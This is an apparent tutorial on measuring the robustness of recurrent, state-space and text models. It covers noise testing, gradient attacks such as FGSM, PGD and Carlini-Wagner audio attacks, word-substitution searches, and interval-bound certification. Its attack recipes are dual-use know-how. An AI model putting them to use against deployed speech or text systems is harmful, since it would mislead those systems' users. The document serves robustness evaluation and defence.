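The trials have to be independent, and repeated noise draws on the same test sequence are independent only for claims about that sequence. Suppose a tester runs 100 sequences with 100 noise draws each and sees no failures. Treating these as 10,000 independent trials would give an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. But if 2% of all sequences fail on every draw, there is a 13% chance that none of them is among the 100 tested. For a claim about new sequences, n is therefore 100 and the limit is 3%.

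The limit on the failure rate also holds only for the noise tested. In the small network, 100 draws of independent errors without a failure would justify a limit of 3%, but a shared offset of the same size causes failures 5.6% of the time. No number of successful draws rules out a rare failing input that a gradient attack, the subject of the next section, might find.

### Robustness curves from a black box

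For a forecaster there may be no clear line between right and wrong, so the evaluator measures how much the error grows. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure that uses only the network's inputs and outputs. For Gaussian noise of size σ, it is

    θ(σ) = the smallest θ for which P(MSE_σ ≤ θ) ≥ 0.95

where MSE_σ is the mean squared error on the whole test set after adding noise. To estimate θ, the evaluator adds fresh noise to the test set, computes the error, and repeats this many times. With 1,000 repetitions, θ is the 950th smallest error. Levene and Harris scale the noise on each numeric feature by that feature's standard deviation and leave categories unchanged. For classifiers, they replace the mean squared error with a score that compares the predicted class probabilities with the correct class.

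Their robustness curve plots the error bound θ(σ) divided by the error without noise, for σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. When they added noise to every numeric feature, the curve reached 2 at σ = 0.15 for a classifier of handwritten digits and at σ = 0.30 for a classifier of breast tumours. For a heart-disease classifier, it reached only 1.94 at σ = 1.

All five of their tests use feedforward networks, so these numbers aren't evidence about recurrent ones. The method should still carry over, since it doesn't use the network's internals. For sequences, the evaluator would also have to choose how the noise is correlated across frames. That choice matters less in most of their tests, which use tables of separate records.

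θ describes the test set as a whole. Averaging over 1,000 sequences hides much of the variation between them, so θ can be close to the average error even if a few sequences have very large ones. If individual failures matter, the evaluator should also plot a high percentile of the error per sequence.

Levene and Harris then fit an S-shaped curve, the Gompertz function, to each robustness curve and derive an index for ranking datasets. The index is misleading because it removes the height of the curve, so the robustness curve is more useful on its own. The index ranks a network that predicts cancer death rates as the most robust of the five, although that network's error doubles at σ = 0.055, sooner than any other's. The heart-disease classifier, whose error never doubles, comes fourth.

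### Estimate the output variance without sampling

If the noise is small, an evaluator with access to the weights can estimate its effect in a single pass. *Robust Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks in Presence of Exogenous Noise* (2021) borrows the idea from the extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that tracks the state of a nonlinear system by approximating it with a linear one at each step. For a vanilla RNN with independent input noise of covariance Σ, the covariance P_t of the hidden state follows

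    P_t = A_t P_(t-1) A_tᵀ + B_t Σ B_tᵀ,   P_0 = 0
    A_t = diag(1 − h_t²) W,   B_t = diag(1 − h_t²) U

The evaluator computes h_t from the clean input. The Jacobian A_t from the first section carries forward noise from earlier frames, and B_t adds the noise from the current frame. If the output is a score vᵀh_T, its variance is vᵀP_T v. For a classifier, v can be the difference between two classes' weight vectors, which makes the score the margin between those classes.

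In the small network, uniform noise between −0.3 and 0.3 has a variance of 0.03. The recursion gives P_1 = 0.0220 and P_2 = 0.0264. The estimated standard deviation of h_2 is therefore 0.162, close to the exact value of 0.161.

The linear approximation is much less reliable for estimating the failure rate. If h_2 were normally distributed with mean 0.371 and standard deviation 0.162, it would fall below zero 1.1% of the time, not 0.7%. The same calculation for the value inside the last tanh, which always has the same sign as h_2, gives 1.9%. The variance describes the typical spread, but failures depend on the tail of the distribution, whose shape the approximation doesn't capture.

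Linearisation can also get the variance itself wrong:

- **Saturated units.** At tanh(3), the slope is only 0.0099. For input noise with a standard deviation of 2, the linear estimate of the output's standard deviation is 0.02, but about 7% of draws change the unit's sign.
- **Unstable states.** If a unit has a recurrent weight of 2 and its state is near 0, the linear estimate doubles at every step. An error of 0.01 becomes 10 after ten steps, although the state can't leave the range from −1 to 1.
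- **Correlated noise.** The recursion assumes that errors at different steps are independent. To handle correlation, the evaluator can make the previous error n_(t-1) part of the state.
- **Stuck or missing readings.** These replace the input with a different value, so the change depends on the signal and may be large. It is simpler to run the network on the faulty sequence.

The paper also assumes that noise doesn't shift the average output. In the small network, noise lowers the average from 0.371 to 0.356. Lim and colleagues derive a related formula for small noise in the hidden state, with one term for the spread and another for this shift.

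The paper's experiments use the estimate as a training penalty. A vanilla RNN that read handwritten digits row by row made far fewer errors under Gaussian noise when training penalised the estimated output variance. This supports using the estimate in training, but an evaluator should compare it with a few thousand random draws of the noise on some of the test sequences before relying on it as a measurement.

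### Recurrent forecasters under sensor faults

Two benchmarks from 2026 tested recurrent forecasters under sensor faults and got different results. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on six datasets. Its faults include distorted spikes, broken relationships between channels, shifts in the signal's behaviour combined with missing data, and sensor errors that spread to other channels. Each fault was placed where it was likely to affect the forecast most. Averaged over the datasets, the LSTM's error under faults was 1.07 times its error on clean data, and the GRU's was 1.14 times. Most other models' errors grew by a factor of more than 20, and some by several hundred.

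A ratio close to 1 may only mean that a model makes little use of its input. For example, a forecaster that always predicts the same number has a ratio of exactly 1. The LSTM and GRU ranked only 14th and 12th on clean data. Every neural network that Zhao and colleagues trained themselves ran for at most ten epochs, which may have been too few for the recurrent ones.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the hidden state smooths out faults, but they don't test this. Another possible cause is that the LSTM's output is bounded. The naive forecaster, which repeats the last reading, had a mean squared error of 129.5 under faults, compared with 1.2 on clean data, so some faulty readings must have been far outside the normal range. The components of an LSTM's hidden state always stay between −1 and 1, so a linear output layer can't follow such readings, whereas many other models can. Clipping the other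 models' inputs to the range of the training data would show how much of the difference comes from this bound.

Results were more mixed under the milder faults in Windmann and colleagues' benchmark. They compared a GRU with six other forecasters on ETTh1, a dataset of readings from an electricity transformer, using four versions of the task that differed in which channels the models forecast and how far ahead. The GRU had the smallest relative increase in error in every version, but at least four other models had a lower error under faults each time. The increase also depended heavily on the task. In the worst fault scenario, the GRU's error rose by 6% when it forecast all seven channels 96 hours ahead, but rose to 5.6 times its error on clean data when it forecast only the oil temperature 6 hours ahead.

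On two other datasets, which cover air pollution in Beijing and the power output of a wind turbine, the GRU had the lowest absolute error in the worst scenario. When Windmann and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds, the ratio of error on faulty data to error on clean data usually changed little, varying by at most 0.118 in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

The results on ETTh1, which is in both benchmarks, show how much the size of the faults matters. Both benchmarks tested a GRU and PatchTST, a transformer for time series, on forecasts of all seven channels 96 hours ahead. Under Zhao and colleagues' faults, PatchTST's average error was 190 times its clean error, and the GRU was far more accurate. Under the worst of Windmann and colleagues' scenarios, PatchTST's error rose by only 31%, to 0.566, still lower than the GRU's 0.707. The benchmarks also differ in training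 and in how much history the models receive, but the contrast is large enough that an evaluator should find out how extreme the sensor's faulty readings can get before choosing between such models.

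## Search for the worst change to continuous inputs

Sensor readings, audio samples and pixel values can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so an attack can follow the gradient of the network's error with respect to its inputs. If the attack finds no change that makes the network fail, either the network is robust to changes up to the size tested or the search was too weak, and the evaluator has to work out which.

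### Carry the gradient back through time

The attacker first chooses a loss L that grows as the answer gets worse, such as the training loss or the best wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. For a vanilla RNN with a single output at the end, one forward pass and one backward pass then give the gradient g_t for every frame:

    forwards:             store h_1, ..., h_T
    start:                a_T = ∂L/∂h_T
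    for t = T, ..., 1:    g_t = Uᵀ diag(1 − h_t²) a_t
                          a_(t-1) = Wᵀ diag(1 − h_t²) a_t

Here a_t is the sensitivity of the loss to the hidden state at step t. An LSTM needs a second such vector for the cell state. The loops in a recurrent network prevent direct use of the chain rule, so *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) unrolled the network to adapt an existing gradient attack to it.

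For the small network with the input (0.4, 0.2), the loss can be −h_2. The backward pass starts with a_2 = −1 and gives g_2 = −0.862, a_1 = −0.431 and g_1 = −0.369. The gradients g_1 and g_2 are the derivatives from the first section with their signs reversed.

### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every component of every frame by the full radius, in whichever direction raises the loss:

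    x'_t = x_t + ε sign(g_t)

*Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (Gong and Poellabauer, 2017) explains why such small changes can have such a large effect. If a linear unit has n inputs and the average size of its weights is m, an attack that moves each input by no more than ε can shift the unit's output by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the length of the recording, and six seconds of audio at 16 kHz contain 96,000 samples.

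Dividing h_2 by the sum of the slopes gives an estimate of 0.302 for the small network's failing radius, as in the CLEVER example in the first section, while the true radius is 0.266. The estimate is too high because tanh is steepest at zero, so the slopes increase as the attack lowers the inputs. The same calculation on the value inside the last tanh gives 0.273, which is closer. Neither number is a bound, so the evaluator should run the network on the changed input and find the failing radius by bisection. FGSM lowers both inputs, which is the best attack here, so bisection gives 0.266.

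Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

    X^(k+1) = Proj(X^(k) + α sign(g^(k)))

Proj moves the sequence back to the nearest point in the perturbation set. For an l_∞ limit, it clips each change to between −ε and ε. For an l_2 limit, the attack usually divides the gradient by its l_2 norm instead of taking signs, and Proj then scales down any change whose norm exceeds the limit. It scales each frame's change separately for a per-frame limit, or the change to the whole sequence by a single factor for a limit on the whole sequence.

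PGD adds nothing in the small network, where the gradient's signs never change. It matters when signals multiply each other, as in gated networks. Suppose the score x_1 x_2 + 0.05 has to stay positive, the input is (0.1, 0.02) and each value can change by up to 0.3. FGSM lowers both values to (−0.2, −0.28), which raises the score to 0.106. PGD with steps of 0.05 also lowers both at first, reaching (0.05, −0.03). There the gradient with respect to x_1 changes sign, so the attack starts to raise x_1 while still lowering x_2. On the fifth step it reaches (0.25, −0.23), where the score is −0.0075.

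### Look for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD test a fixed radius. A minimum-distortion search, of the type that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner developed for images, looks for the smallest change δ that causes a failure:

    minimise  ‖δ‖² + c · loss(X + δ)

The loss is zero once the answer is wrong. If c is too small, the search returns a small change that leaves the answer correct, so the attacker tries several values of c and keeps the smallest change that succeeds.

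For the small network, the loss can be the value inside the last tanh, or zero if that value is negative. With c = 0.5, the search lowers the inputs by 0.115 and 0.250 and stops while the answer is still "positive". With c above about 0.644, it finds the smallest l_2 change from the second section, lowering the inputs by 0.151 and 0.322.

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, applied this approach to Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser built on an LSTM. They took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong target transcripts for each, counting a success only if the output matched the target exactly. They backpropagated the gradient through the LSTM and the audio preprocessing to the raw samples. After each success, they lowered the limit on the perturbation's peak loudness and searched again, until they found no solution.

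The attack succeeded for every pair of recording and target. On average, the perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about 2.8% of the recording's peak. Some perturbations were only 15 decibels quieter, with peaks about 18% of the recording's.

The loss also affected how quiet the perturbations could be. The first loss kept trying to make the recogniser more certain of letters it already had right. A second loss ignored those letters and cut the average perturbation to −38 decibels, or 1.3% of the peak. But these quieter perturbations worked reliably only when the recogniser chose the most likely letter in each frame, not when it compared several possible transcripts.

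The 2018 attack fed the altered file directly to the recogniser, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) hid perturbations beneath louder sounds that mask them. A listening study confirmed that the perturbations were effectively imperceptible, and the attack still succeeded on every full-sentence target. They also built perturbations that survived simulated room distortions, a weaker result than a successful attack in a real room.

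### Treat the attack as a control problem

The live attack of Deka and colleagues treats the perturbation as a control input that steers the hidden state off course. They compare a run on the clean input with a run on the changed one and follow the gap e between the two hidden states. In their continuous-time approximation, the gap obeys

    de/dt = A e + B d

where d is the change to the current frame. A describes how the existing gap evolves, and B describes how the change enters the state. Both matrices vary along the sequence. The simplest version of the attack sets

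    d = α sign(Bᵀ ∇V)

where V measures how far the changed run has moved from the region of the correct class, or simply from the clean run. The attack needs only one Jacobian per step. Because B itself depends on d, a slower version solves for the two together by repeated substitution.

The stepwise attack optimizes each change for the current step, which may weaken the attack at later steps. Suppose the recurrent weight in the small network is −0.5 and the input is (−0.4, 0.2), so h_2 is again 0.371. An attacker can lower h_2 by raising the first input and lowering the second, and changing each by 0.266 flips the answer. An attack that lowers the hidden state at every step lowers both inputs and needs changes of about 0.575. On a toy task with a two-unit GRU, Deka and colleagues compared the stepwise attack with an optimal-control search over the whole sequence. Both attacks fooled the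 network on the one signal shown in the paper.

They also derive conditions under which the gap is certain to grow. The main one is that the matrix measure μ(−A) is negative at every state. For a single hidden unit, this means the recurrent weight times the slope of tanh must exceed 1 everywhere. In the small network, that product never exceeds 0.5, yet a failing input exists, so the condition isn't necessary for an attack to succeed.

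No vanilla RNN can meet the condition at every state, because its hidden values stay between −1 and 1 and the gap between two runs can't keep growing at such a rate. The condition can hold only in part of the state space, while both runs stay there. A further theorem requires Bᵀe to be nonzero for every nonzero gap e. Deka and colleagues call this requirement very mild when the hidden state and the frame have the same size, but some gaps always violate it when the hidden state is larger, as in all four of their test networks. Even a growing gap doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, because both states may remain in the region of the same class. The theorems help explain why perturbations spread, but they don't establish that a given input has an adversarial perturbation within a given radius.

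One experiment tested the attack on a GRU that recognises six activities from nine motion-sensor channels, allowing changes of up to 0.15 per value. The attack changed the GRU's answer for every sitting and standing signal tested, and for 85% to 89% of signals from walking, climbing stairs and descending stairs. It succeeded on only 21% of signals from people lying down. Without a stronger attack for comparison, that low figure could mean either that the GRU is robust on these signals or that the search is weak.

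### Check whether the search is too weak

Gradients often vanish on long sequences. Gong and Poellabauer observed this in WaveRNN, which classifies raw audio using convolutional layers followed by an LSTM. In clips of 96,000 samples, the gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000. They attribute this to the slope of tanh never exceeding 1, but they omit the recurrent weights from their derivation, and these weights can make the product of Jacobians grow.

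FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient works until it rounds to zero. If the gradient halves with each step back in time, it rounds to zero after about 150 steps in single precision, and the attack leaves all earlier frames unchanged. The evaluator should plot the size of the gradient for each frame and repeat the calculation in double precision. In an l_2 attack, rescaling each frame's gradient separately keeps the last few frames from dominating.

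To get around the vanishing gradient, Gong and Poellabauer replaced the LSTM with convolutional layers, attacked that substitute and tested the altered clips on WaveRNN. With changes of 0.015 on audio scaled to between 0 and 1, WaveRNN's error rate in telling sad from angry speech rose from 16% to 48%, close to guessing. They didn't report a direct attack on WaveRNN, so the experiment doesn't show how many failures such an attack would have missed because of the vanishing gradient.

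A saturated gate can hide a failure even on a short sequence. Suppose the following score has to stay positive:

    s = 0.5 + 0.1 x_2 − σ(50 x_1 − 10)

At the input (0, 0), the gate is almost shut and the gradient with respect to x_1 is only −0.0023. By linear extrapolation, x_1 would have to rise by about 220 to flip the answer, but a rise of 0.2 is enough. An l_2 version of PGD with a radius of 0.25 puts nearly all of the perturbation into x_2, whose gradient is 0.1. It settles at a score of 0.475, and more steps don't help.

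Restarts help because the search opens the gate and finds the failure from any starting point that raises x_1 by at least 0.1. About a quarter of random points in the allowed disc qualify, so ten restarts miss the failure less than 6% of the time. In a sequence with thousands of frames, a random l_2 change rarely moves any one frame that far, so some restarts should begin partway towards a test sequence from another class. An l_∞ attack with a radius of 0.25 would have succeeded immediately because it ignores the size of the gradient.

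Too few steps can also hide a failure. In the earlier example with the score x_1 x_2 + 0.05, PGD finds no failure in its first four steps but finds one on the fifth. If the attack starts at random, the evaluator should first check that the number of steps times the step size is at least 2ε, so that a value starting at one end of its range can reach the other. The evaluator should then try, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, and keep increasing the number until accuracy under attack stops falling. Any failing input found along the way counts, even if later steps move away from it.

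A gradient-free search tests for all of these problems at once. It tries a random change, keeps it if the loss rises, and repeats. For sequences, these changes should include bursts over consecutive frames and changes to early frames alone. Such searches need many more runs of the network but can be effective. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) made a speech classifier output their chosen wrong label in 87% of attacks, without using its parameters or architecture. If a gradient-free search finds failures that PGD missed, the PGD result overstates the network's robustness.

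The results can also reveal a weak attack. Accuracy under the worst perturbation can't exceed clean accuracy, because the perturbation set includes the unchanged input. It also can't rise with the radius, because a larger set contains the smaller one. In Gong and Poellabauer's gender-recognition test, WaveRNN's error rate fluctuated as the perturbation grew, so the attack must have missed failures at some of the larger radii.

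At a very large radius, accuracy under attack should fall to zero. Deka and colleagues' attack on a vanilla RNN that reads handwritten digits row by row gave these results:

| Largest change per pixel | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 96 | 61.3 | 29.8 | 12.8 | 10.3 |

The last value is about what random guessing would achieve with ten digits. An attacker who knows the correct digit should be able to push accuracy below that, so the next steps would be a larger radius and a stronger search. The one exception is a network that gives the same answer to every input, since no attack can change its answer.

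### Gradient attacks on state-space models

Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) give an instructive example of false reassurance in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*. They tested S4, DSS and S5, whose state updates use fixed parameters. They also tested Mamba, as well as Mega, which combines a state-space layer with attention. The models read images as sequences of pixels. On handwritten digits, perturbations could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

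They compared ordinary training with several kinds of adversarial training, which fits the model to perturbed inputs. PGD training uses inputs altered by PGD, while TRADES also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and altered inputs. They then ran a ten-step PGD attack and AutoAttack, which combines four searches: two gradient searches that adjust their own step size, a minimum-distortion search and a gradient-free search. The table gives percentage accuracy on the digits.

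| Model and training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4, ordinary | 99.16 | 4.57 | 0.07 |
| Mamba, ordinary | 98.93 | 25.53 | 0.09 |
| S4, PGD training | 53.26 | 99.92 | 0.26 |
| Mamba, PGD training | 37.18 | 99.87 | 0.53 |
| S4, TRADES | 99.29 | 99.11 | 89.01 |
| Mega, TRADES | 99.24 | 99.05 | 11.09 |
| Mamba, TRADES | 98.84 | 98.86 | 53.03 |

After PGD training, S4 was far more accurate under PGD than on clean images, which shows that the attack had failed. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to almost zero. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to PGD by learning spurious features. The ten-step PGD attack also made S4 and Mega look equally robust after TRADES training, although their accuracy under AutoAttack differed by 78 points. Ten steps may also have been too few, since ten steps of 0.04 can't move a pixel across the full range of 0.6.

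Some of the paper's conclusions depend on results from PGD, the weaker attack. For example, Qi and colleagues suggest that Mamba's input-dependent parameters help it cope with adversarial inputs, because it kept 25.5% accuracy under PGD after ordinary training. Under AutoAttack, it did no better than the other models. Another training method, YOPO, gave every model exactly 11.35% accuracy on clean images and under both attacks. That is the share of 1s in the standard test set, so the models were probably predicting "1" for every image.

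On small colour photographs, with a radius of 0.031, the two attacks gave more similar results. S4 with PGD training kept 36.2% accuracy under PGD and 30.9% under AutoAttack. But the choice of attack could still reverse a conclusion. Qi and colleagues propose an extra module that rescales a state-space layer's output. After PGD training, one version raised DSS's accuracy under PGD from 37.3% to 40.7% but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.7% to 28.5%.

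Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than the measurements. In the scalar case, Mamba's input coefficient is b(exp(aΔ) − 1)/a, which approaches bΔ and so shrinks to zero as the time step Δ approaches zero. Yet they argue that errors can explode in this limit because the coefficient contains the inverse of a number close to zero. They also argue that fixed-parameter models have an unavoidable minimum error that grows with sequence length, but this minimum is proportional to the square of the average perturbation, so it disappears when positive and negative changes cancel out.

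*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) attacks Spacetime, a state-space model that forecasts time series. In the main test, Spacetime predicts a customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead from the previous 84 hours. The attacker may make any change that doesn't trigger an anomaly detector. The gradient attack takes steps of a fixed length and stops at the first one that would trigger the detector, so it never searches along the edge of the permitted set, as an attack with a true projection would.

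They compared it with an attack that needs no gradient at all and, in its simplest form, multiplies the whole input history by one factor:

    1 ± (δ − s) / ‖y‖

Here δ is the alarm threshold, s is a safety margin and y contains the true future values. This works because a good forecaster responds almost linearly to small changes, so scaling the history scales the forecast. The attacker has to know or predict y, which makes the attack harder to use in real time.

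The table gives the mean absolute error on three other datasets.

| Dataset | Clean | Gradient attack | Scaling attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.2607 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 8.89 | 12.43 |
| US births | 379.1 | 379.5 | 922.4 |

On the births data, the gradient attack had almost no effect, while the scaling attack more than doubled the error. On the river data, the error was lower under the gradient attack than without an attack, so the attack improved the forecasts unless the two errors come from different test periods. An evaluator who ran only the gradient attack could easily have concluded that the forecaster was robust on both datasets.

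Anand and Pappas also give an exact answer for a simplified forecaster without nonlinear layers. Its forecast is Hu for some matrix H and input history u, so the largest possible effect of a change with an l_2 norm of 1 is the largest singular value of H. Evaluators can check their attack code against this value, because a working l_2 attack on the linear model should reach it.

Their analysis predicts that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the history if the encoder's state matrix is unstable, meaning that it has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value. In their experiment, the error grew with the length of the history, but the encoders were stable, with largest eigenvalues between 0.87 and 0.93. The growth must have had another cause, so the experiment doesn't test that prediction.

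More steps, restarts, gradient-free searches and large-radius tests apply unchanged to state-space models, but the gradient diagnostics depend on the model's design. In a fixed-parameter layer such as S4, the influence of an input k steps earlier is C Aᵏ B, where B feeds the input into the state, A updates the state and C reads it out. This influence is the same for every input and can be computed directly, although the nonlinear layers between these layers can still hide failures. In Mamba, the time step depends on the input and can mask a gradient just as a saturated gate does. Restarts should therefore include inputs that push the time step towards both ends of its range.

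## Search for the worst change to words and symbols

A recurrent network that reads text looks up each word in a table and uses the word's vector as the frame. Only the vectors in the table correspond to words, so an attacker can't adjust a frame by an arbitrary small amount. The attacker has to search a finite but usually enormous set of altered texts.

### From a gradient to a word

Suppose a word has the vector (0, 0) and the gradient of the loss there is (0.9, −0.1). An FGSM step with a radius of 0.3 moves the vector to (0.3, −0.3). If the only other words are at (0.4, −1) and (1, 0.2), the original word is still the nearest, so rounding to the nearest word undoes the attack.

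In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues got around this problem by using only the signs of the derivatives. They picked a word in the text and replaced it with the dictionary word z that minimises

    ‖ sign(x_i − z) − sign(J_i) ‖

Here x_i is the original word's vector, and J_i is the part of the Jacobian that gives the effect of x_i on the current class's score. The rule favours words whose vectors differ from x_i in the direction that should lower this score, in as many components as possible. The attack repeats this step for other words until the predicted class changes.

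In the example, the rule chooses the word at (0.4, −1) because both components have the right sign. To first order, that word raises the loss by 0.46. The word at (1, 0.2) would raise it by 0.88, but one of its components has the wrong sign. HotFlip, a later attack, avoids this weakness by ranking replacements according to the estimated change in the loss. The estimate can still be far off, because two words are often too far apart for a linear approximation to be accurate.

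Papernot and colleagues tested their attack on an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The network had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each represented as a vector of 128 numbers, and it averaged its hidden states over the whole review before classifying it. The attack changed the classification of all 2,000 training reviews, which averaged 71.06 words, by replacing an average of 9.18 words in each.

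That result was early evidence that gradient attacks could work on text, but it is a poor measure of robustness. The LSTM classified every training review correctly but only 78.21% of the test reviews, and the attack figures cover only the training reviews. The algorithm also doesn't specify which word to change next, so choosing the words better might have reduced the number of changes needed. A second experiment, on a vanilla RNN with numerical inputs and outputs, changed two chosen output values by altering the inputs that most influenced them. The paper shows one example and gives no success rate.

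### Search over allowed substitutes

Later attacks usually replace each word only with one from a list of similar words. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allows up to eight substitutes per word, taken from its nearby words in a vector space that keeps antonyms apart. It then uses a language model to remove substitutes that make the sentence much less likely.

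They define each list relative to the original text, so an attacker can't replace a word and then replace the replacement. Repeated replacements can change the meaning greatly. When Jia and colleagues grouped all words connected by chains of neighbours, one group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

A text of 20 words with eight substitutes each has 9^20, or about 10^19, versions. Attackers therefore use search methods that examine only a small share of them:

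- **Greedy search** makes the replacement that lowers the correct class's score the most, keeps it, and repeats. TextFooler, a widely used greedy attack, saves time by first ranking the words by importance.
- **Beam search** keeps several of the best altered texts after each round and extends all of them.
- **Population-based search**, such as a genetic algorithm, keeps a larger set of altered texts, combines pairs of them and makes random replacements.

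Greedy search can miss failures when words interact. Suppose the score x_1 x_2 + 0.5 must stay positive and both words start with the value 1. The first word can change to −0.4 or 2, and the second can change to −0.3. Greedy search changes the first word to −0.4, which lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.1. Every further change raises the score, so the search stops without finding a failure. A beam search that keeps two texts also keeps the one with only the second word changed, which has a score of 0.2. Changing the first word to 2 in that text lowers the score to −0.1. A genetic search can find the same failure by combining a text whose first word was changed to 2 with a text whose second word was changed to −0.3.

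Researchers have tried all three kinds of search on LSTMs. Papernot and colleagues' attack is a simple greedy search, since it never reverses a replacement. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) uses something close to a beam search, with HotFlip generating the five most promising altered versions of each film-review sentence. The attack could delete up to two common words such as "the" and replace up to two words with synonyms. It cut an LSTM's accuracy from 84.6% to 71.9%.

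Jia and colleagues used the genetic attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), with a population of 60 and 40 rounds per review. Under this attack, an LSTM with ordinary training had 6.9% accuracy. These figures don't show which search is strongest, because the genetic attack could change every word that had a substitute, and the reviews could be hundreds of words long.

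A fair comparison of search methods has to hold the allowed changes fixed. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compared greedy and genetic search this way on BERT, a transformer. Under TextFooler's rules for allowed changes, greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of film-review sentences and genetic search on 95.0%. Genetic search ran the model about 3,226 times per sentence, compared with 77 for greedy search. TextFooler had looked stronger than the genetic attack in earlier work only because its rules were looser.

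An evaluator should report the search settings and the allowed changes separately. The software package *TextAttack* (2020) does this for its version of the genetic attack. The search settings include a population of 60 and a maximum of 20 rounds, and the rules on allowed changes include changing at most 20% of the words.

### Check that the altered text keeps its label

Replacing words can change the correct label, just as editing a string of symbols can. In one positive review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic" with "sappy", so "negative" may well be the correct label for the edited review. Counting such cases as failures inflates the failure rate.

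Another problem is that the search can produce ungrammatical text. In Papernot and colleagues' published example, the attack turned "I wouldn't rent this one" into "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". The review is arguably still negative, so the model's new answer is a mistake, but few real reviews would contain that sentence.

Morris and colleagues propose four constraints on altered text:

- **Meaning:** the text still means the same.
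- **Grammar:** the changes introduce no grammatical errors.
- **Overlap:** the number of changed characters stays within a limit.
- **Non-suspicion:** a reader can't tell that someone has altered the text.

The constraints to place on the changes depend on the threat. For example, someone who alters a copied essay to get past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, while a test of resistance to typos should allow misspellings.

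They then asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. Reviews altered by the genetic attack to fool an LSTM averaged 2.70, and reviews altered by TextFooler to fool BERT averaged 3.28. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 32% of the genetic attack's changes and 50% of TextFooler's. Judges shown a mixture of real sentences and sentences altered by TextFooler told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

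Morris and colleagues used further human ratings to build a stricter version of TextFooler. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the vectors of the old and new words, at least 0.98 between encodings of the old and new sentences, and no new errors found by the grammar checker. The judges' average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. On five datasets, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

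Most of that drop comes from the threshold on word similarity. On long film reviews, the stricter attack succeeded 13.9% of the time with this threshold and 87.1% without it. Removing the grammar check instead raised the rate only to 15.0%. A strict threshold excludes some valid synonyms, so the low success rates may overstate BERT's robustness. They aren't evidence of how much an LSTM's failure rate would fall.

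Some other human evaluations of TextFooler are more favourable. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced the attack, people labelled 100 altered film-review sentences that had fooled an LSTM, and 92% of the labels matched those of the originals. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) rates TextFooler as generally the best of three attacks, but this ranking doesn't show that its altered texts are good enough. However, *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that human accuracy on TextFooler's altered texts dropped to 71.5% when the task was to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. One bad substitution changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer".

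These results are compatible, because a film review can change its meaning without changing its sentiment, while a single word can decide the answer for a pair of questions. The evaluator should therefore ask people for the label the task requires, without showing them the original text or the network's answer. Including some unaltered texts shows how often the judges disagree with the official labels anyway.

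Suppose an attack changes the model's answer on 80 of 100 texts, and judges confirm the original label for 92% of the altered ones. That leaves about 74 valid failures. The true number may be higher, because the attack stopped at the first change that altered the answer and might have found valid changes for some of the other six texts if it had continued. Applying the constraints during the search avoids this problem.

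### Certify every allowed edit

Jia and colleagues' film reviews have a median of 10^31 allowed versions, far too many to test one by one, so they used interval bounds. For each word, they construct the smallest box that contains the vectors of the word and all its substitutes:

    lower bound of component j = smallest value of component j among these words
    upper bound of component j = largest value of component j among these words

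The next step is to compute bounds on every later value in the network, using the same kind of bound propagation that works for continuous inputs. If the correct class has the highest score for every value within the final bounds, no combination of substitutes can change the prediction.

A box also contains points that aren't words, which can make a proof fail unnecessarily. Suppose a word has the vector (0.4, 0.1), its only substitute has (0.8, 0.5), and the network's score is the first component minus the second. The score is 0.3 for both words. But the box also contains (0.4, 0.5), where the score is −0.1, so the proof fails even though both words are safe.

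Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by training the network to minimize the upper bound on its loss. The training also adjusted the word vectors so that the boxes fitted more tightly. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their LSTMs on 1,000 film reviews.

| Training | Under genetic attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| With randomly altered reviews | 33.0 | 0.0 |
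| With interval bounds | 64.7 | 63.0 |

The exact accuracy on the worst allowed version of each review lies between the two figures in each row. These figures differ by only 1.7 points for the network trained with interval bounds. For the network trained on randomly altered reviews, the exact accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 33%.

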